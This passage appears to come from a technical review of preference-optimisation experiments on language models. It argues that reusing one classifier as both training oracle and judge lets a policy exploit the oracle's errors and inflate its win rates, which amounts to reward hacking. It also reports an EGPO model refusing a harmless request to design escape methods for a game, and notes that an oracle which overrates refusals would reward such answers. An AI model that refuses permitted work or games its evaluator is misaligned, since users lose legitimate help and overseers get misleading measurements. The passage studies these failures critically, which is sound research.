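To test EGPO on a language model, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on public preference data and treated the resulting classifier's outputs as the ground truth. They used this one classifier to label the training comparisons, choose the two best of each method's ten checkpoints, and evaluate the final comparisons, which used ten responses to each of 100 prompts. EGPO's two checkpoints won 76.9% and 77.4% of comparisons against the reference policy. The best results for mirror descent, Nash-MD and MPO were between 71.9% and 72.9%.

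Like the COMAL experiment by Liu and colleagues, this test compares optimisers but can't reveal an error in the oracle, since any response that the classifier overrates counts as a success in both training and evaluation. A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose all responses are equally good, and the oracle gives each response y an undeserved bonus e(y), so that

P-hat(y ≻ y′) = 1/2 + e(y) − e(y′).

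If the bonuses are normally distributed over the reference policy's responses with standard deviation s, the regularised Nash policy's win rate against the reference policy, as scored by the same oracle, is

1/2 + s²/β.

Its true win rate is exactly 50%. With s = 0.05, the apparent win rate is 52.5% at β = 0.1 and 75% at β = 0.01, so the false gain grows as the penalty weakens. EGPO's test used β = 0.1, where s would have to be about 0.16 for error alone to produce a 77% win rate. That is a large error, so some of EGPO's gain is probably real.

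The printed outputs still raise some concern. One prompt asks how to design escape methods for a game about robbing a shop. The EGPO model answers that designing such a game would be a crime and recommends puzzles instead. Zhou and colleagues describe EGPO's answers as explaining the harm and offering a safe alternative, but a game designer would probably call this refusal a mistake. If the classifier overrates refusals, training would produce more refusals like this and raise the measured win rate.

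They also interpret one result as evidence of non-transitive preferences. MPO did worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD directly. Both methods beat the reference policy, so the results don't form a cycle. Averages over many responses can show this pattern even when a single reward explains every preference, and the difference against the reference policy is only one to three points.

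Other studies of preference games differ in how well they separate the two roles:

| Study | Source of training votes | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Gemma 2B classifier | the same classifier |
| Liu and colleagues | mixture of two reward models | the same mixture |
| Ye and colleagues | 8B preference model | the same model, and GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Rosset and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 |
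| Wu and colleagues | PairRM | GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Gemma 2B judge | Gemma 27B |
| Ahmed and colleagues | PairRM or a reward model | three outside models |

A different judge helps only where its errors differ from the training oracle's, and model judges tend to err on the same prompts. Two Gemma models may share more errors than models from different developers. Human votes would be a better check, and evaluation needs far fewer of them than training does. A thousand independent comparisons are enough to measure a win rate to within about three percentage points.

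The convergence theorems concern exploitability, or distance from equilibrium, but these experiments report win rates against a few chosen opponents. Even with a perfect judge, those win rates would give only a lower limit on exploitability. In EGPO's test, for example, one version of Online IPO lost to EGPO 66% of the time, so that version's exploitability under the classifier was at least 0.16. EGPO did not lose to any rival in the table, but a new opponent trained specifically to beat it might still succeed.

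### Flipped labels in fixed datasets

Experiments that reverse a stated share of labels before DPO-type training have a known label error rate, which is an advantage over most of the tests above. But they are offline, with responses fixed in advance, so a wrong label can't change what the model generates next or which pairs the oracle labels.

Training experiments also tend to mix two effects. In IPO, flipping each label with probability q makes the labels less informative and also acts like a stronger KL penalty. A drop in performance may therefore only mean that the penalty was too strong for the noisy labels. An experimenter can check this by repeating the noisy run with β multiplied by 1 − 2q, which restores the target that clean labels would give. Any drop in performance that remains comes from the limited number of labels or from the optimiser.

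### Predictions that still need a test

None of the four studies by Swamy, Zhou, Tiapkin, Ahmed and their colleagues combines cyclic preferences, a controlled rate of wrong votes and a measurement of true exploitability. A small game would be enough to combine all three, and several predictions for it follow from the proofs.

The first concerns the kind of error. In the earlier example, 18% of the labels were wrong, all in favour of the assertive response, so training should converge to that response. If the same share of labels were reversed at random, training should still converge to the accurate response. Testing both versions would show whether the direction of the errors matters more than their number.

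Experiments could also vary when the faults in the preference feedback occur. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, the Nash-MD recursion predicts that only late faults have much effect on the final policy, but a neural network may not recover from early ones. Training both with the same faults would show whether the prediction also holds for the network.

A third test could settle whether a network needs the growing batches that the theorem by Tiapkin and colleagues requires. It would compare two training runs with a shrinking step size and the same total number of votes, one with a fixed batch size and the other with growing batches. If exploitability keeps falling in the fixed-batch run, the requirement is probably an artifact of the proof. If it levels off well above that of the other run, growing batches may be necessary in practice too.
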